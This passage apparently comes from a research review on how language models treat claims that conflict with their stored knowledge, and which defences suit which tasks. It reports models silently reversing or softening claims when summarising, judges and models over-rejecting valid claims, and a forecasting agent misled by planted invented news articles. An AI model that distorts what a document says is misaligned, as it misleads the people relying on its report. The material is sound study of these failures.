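Resistance also causes errors when a user only wants to know what a document contains. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. The models agreed with the claim in one version and disagreed with it in the other. The researchers then asked for summaries and calculated:

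faithfulness gap = faithful summaries when the model agrees − faithful summaries when it disagrees

The gap ranged from 4 to 32 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised 67% of the opposing documents faithfully. The gap was close to zero on subjective or unsettled questions, where the models had no firm belief. This suggests that models would report most novel claims faithfully but might alter true news that contradicts what they have learned.

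When Claude reasoned before summarising, it was faithful to only 10% of the opposing documents. Reasoning also lowered its faithfulness to the documents it should have agreed with, to 42%, because it became suspicious of correct but surprising claims.

The abstract describes these changes as undisclosed, but the paper's measure also counts open refusals and visible corrections as failures. It also counts replacing "confirmed" with "claims", which some readers would want. The most harmful failure is reversing a claim without warning. On safety-related topics, one version of the open model Tulu-3 70B did this with 47% of opposing documents. Claude did this with 1%, and more often refused openly.

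This kind of reversal almost disappeared with real text. When the researchers gave seven models 328 health-misinformation posts, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. The models still failed to report 37% to 46% of the posts faithfully when asked directly, mostly because they softened the wording. The documents in the main test imitated the findings of large institutions, so their confident tone may have strengthened the conflict with stored knowledge.

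Much of the gap appeared when developers trained the models to prefer some answers over others. This stage widened the gap from 4 to 31 points for Tulu-3 70B. The researchers repeated the stage on another model but marked faithful summaries as the better answers, which cut the gap from 22 to 11 points.

Models that grade other models' answers can fail in the same way. GPT-4o, used as a judge, often rejected answers that matched a false reference. Lee and colleagues found that this problem nearly vanished when the replacement reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief. The judges could evidently follow a reference, but often didn't when it contradicted their stored knowledge. GPT-4o also did worse with false references on FreshQA, a question set that includes facts that change over time. A judge with this weakness could mark an up-to-date answer wrong because its own knowledge is out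 of date.

### Tests that score true and false claims together

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can become better at judging new claims without becoming more suspicious of all of them. GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated American adults, rated from 1 to 7 how believable it found 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training data ended. Before some of the ratings, the model read a briefing on common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false.

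The briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false ones from 3.25 to 2.63. The reminder mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When that model read about the tactics without the reminder, its rating of false claims didn't fall, but its rating of true ones fell from 5.26 to 4.82, a harm that a test with only false claims would have missed.

But GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may have helped the models recognise GPT-4o's writing style rather than falsehood. A false claim stated without persuasive wording, such as a wrong election result, would also give them little to detect.

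Other tests use closely matched material. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) asks each question with no added text, a misleading hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text. *Resist and Update* (2026) has a simulated user disagree with the model, either offering real evidence or only applying pressure. It states how reliable the user is, so the correct level of confidence can be calculated. If two answers start out equally likely and the user is right 80% of the time, the model should be 80% confident in the user's answer. If a second, independent source with the same reliability agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 94%. A source that is right only half the time should not change the model's confidence.

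*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports separate scores for accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones. In one part of its test, leading models rejected nearly all the invalid claims, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also rejected 60% of the valid ones.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests an instruction to be sceptical of sources. It scores the instruction by adding the change in accuracy with false passages to the change with true ones, which treats both kinds of passage as equally common. This score can mislead when they are not. For example, if the instruction raised accuracy by 10 points with false passages and lowered it by 4 with true ones, the net score would be +6, but average accuracy would fall by 1.2 points if 80% of passages were true.

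### Which defence suits which task?

No defence works best for every task. The matches in this table are a judgement based on separate studies, because nobody has compared all these defences on the same tasks:

| Task | Most suitable defence | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from a trusted, current document | Rely more on the supplied text | Protection if the document is wrong |
| Answering questions about stable facts | Rely less on the supplied text | New findings and corrections |
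| Looking up health advice | Give more weight to credible sources | Good information from little-known sources |
| Following breaking news | Check a second, independent source | True stories that only one outlet has |
| Summarising a document | State claims with attribution | A verdict on whether they are true |

**Adjusting reliance on the text.** Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, built a control for this. They trained one small model to follow the supplied text and another to follow its stored knowledge. As a large model writes, software adjusts its score for each possible next token:

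adjusted score = large model's score + α × (text-following model's score − memory-following model's score)

A positive α increases reliance on the text, and a negative one reduces it. Suppose the large model scores its stored answer 3 and the supplied answer 2, and the bracketed term is −1 for the stored answer and +1 for the supplied one. If these are the only options, the supplied answer's probability is 27% when α is 0, 73% when α is 1, and 5% when α is −1.

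The method could make the model follow the supplied text more or less closely. On one set of questions, it raised Qwen2.5-72B's score for following the text from 43 to 89 out of 100, and setting α to −2 lowered the score by about 33 points. Strong settings also reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge, from 86.5% to 83.1% when α was 2 and to 85.0% when it was −2.

The formula's main limitation is that it doesn't account for whether the text is true. An α that makes the model more likely to adopt a correction also makes it more likely to adopt a hoax, so someone has to know in advance how trustworthy the text is. Wang and colleagues leave choosing α automatically to future work.

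**Weighing sources.** Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance by a weight for its type of source:

ranking score = relevance × source weight

A forum post with a relevance of 0.9 and a weight of 0.4 scores 0.36, so it ranks below a medical page with a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.54. On 120 health documents, this weighting raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The weight comes from a label outside the text, so official-sounding wording alone can't raise it.

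The test was small, and the labels reliably identified the weak sources. On the open web, a hoaxer may be able to publish through a respectable-looking press-release service. Reranking also does nothing in a data void, where a low-scoring page still comes first because there is nothing better to rank above it. A minimum score would exclude that page, but also true reports from new or obscure sites. Blocking sites that host users' posts would also exclude some true reports.

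Asking a model to judge credibility for itself may add little. In a preliminary experiment for *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model assess the trustworthiness of documents raised its score on a test of common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

A second source helps only if it's independent. In the example above, the rise from 80% to 94% confidence disappears if the second witness is repeating the first. In Zhang and Stadie's version of the AIA Forecaster, for example, ten agents search for news, and a supervisor can search again and overrule them. When the agents' searches could find the invented article, the supervisor overruled them in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those runs, it moved the forecast towards the article, which its own searches had also found.

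Other reports give mixed evidence about how well chatbots handle false claims already in circulation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots debunked most of the foreign falsehoods in the test and were better than search engines at not spreading them. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A second source helps only if the chatbot uses it, and chatbots didn't always use Full Fact's corrections.

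To make a system compare sources, developers can divide the news archive into parts, have the system make a separate forecast from each part, and take the median. One false article then affects only one forecast. Zhang and Stadie found that this stopped a single invented article but not rewritten copies of it. A filter that removes suspicious passages also stopped the single article, but let through a genuine article with one altered figure.

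Both defences together stopped these attacks with four false articles, but not with sixteen. Even without an attack, they discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the decisions, though some of those decisions might have changed on a second run anyway. They also needed 48 model calls instead of one. The combination might be worthwhile for an automated trading system, but it requires control over the news archive, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

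A model can report that a document recommends a treatment and add separately that medical evidence contradicts the recommendation. Zahraei and colleagues count this response as faithful, and it also warns the reader. But a badly worded instruction can prevent it. When the researchers told models to be faithful and add no opinions of their own, ten of fifteen models improved and five got worse. Gemma-3 12B had often added a separate disclaimer on sensitive social topics, and its faithfulness on those topics fell by 26 points when the instruction ruled out such disclaimers.

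Attribution has the smallest drawback of these defences when a person reads the answer, because it keeps the true news in. It helps much less when software acts on the answer. With the invented article in its search results, the AIA supervisor noted weak sourcing in 29% of runs, such as only one report mentioning the event. But the system used the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. An automated system therefore also needs a rule for handling doubtful sources, such as waiting for a person to check them.
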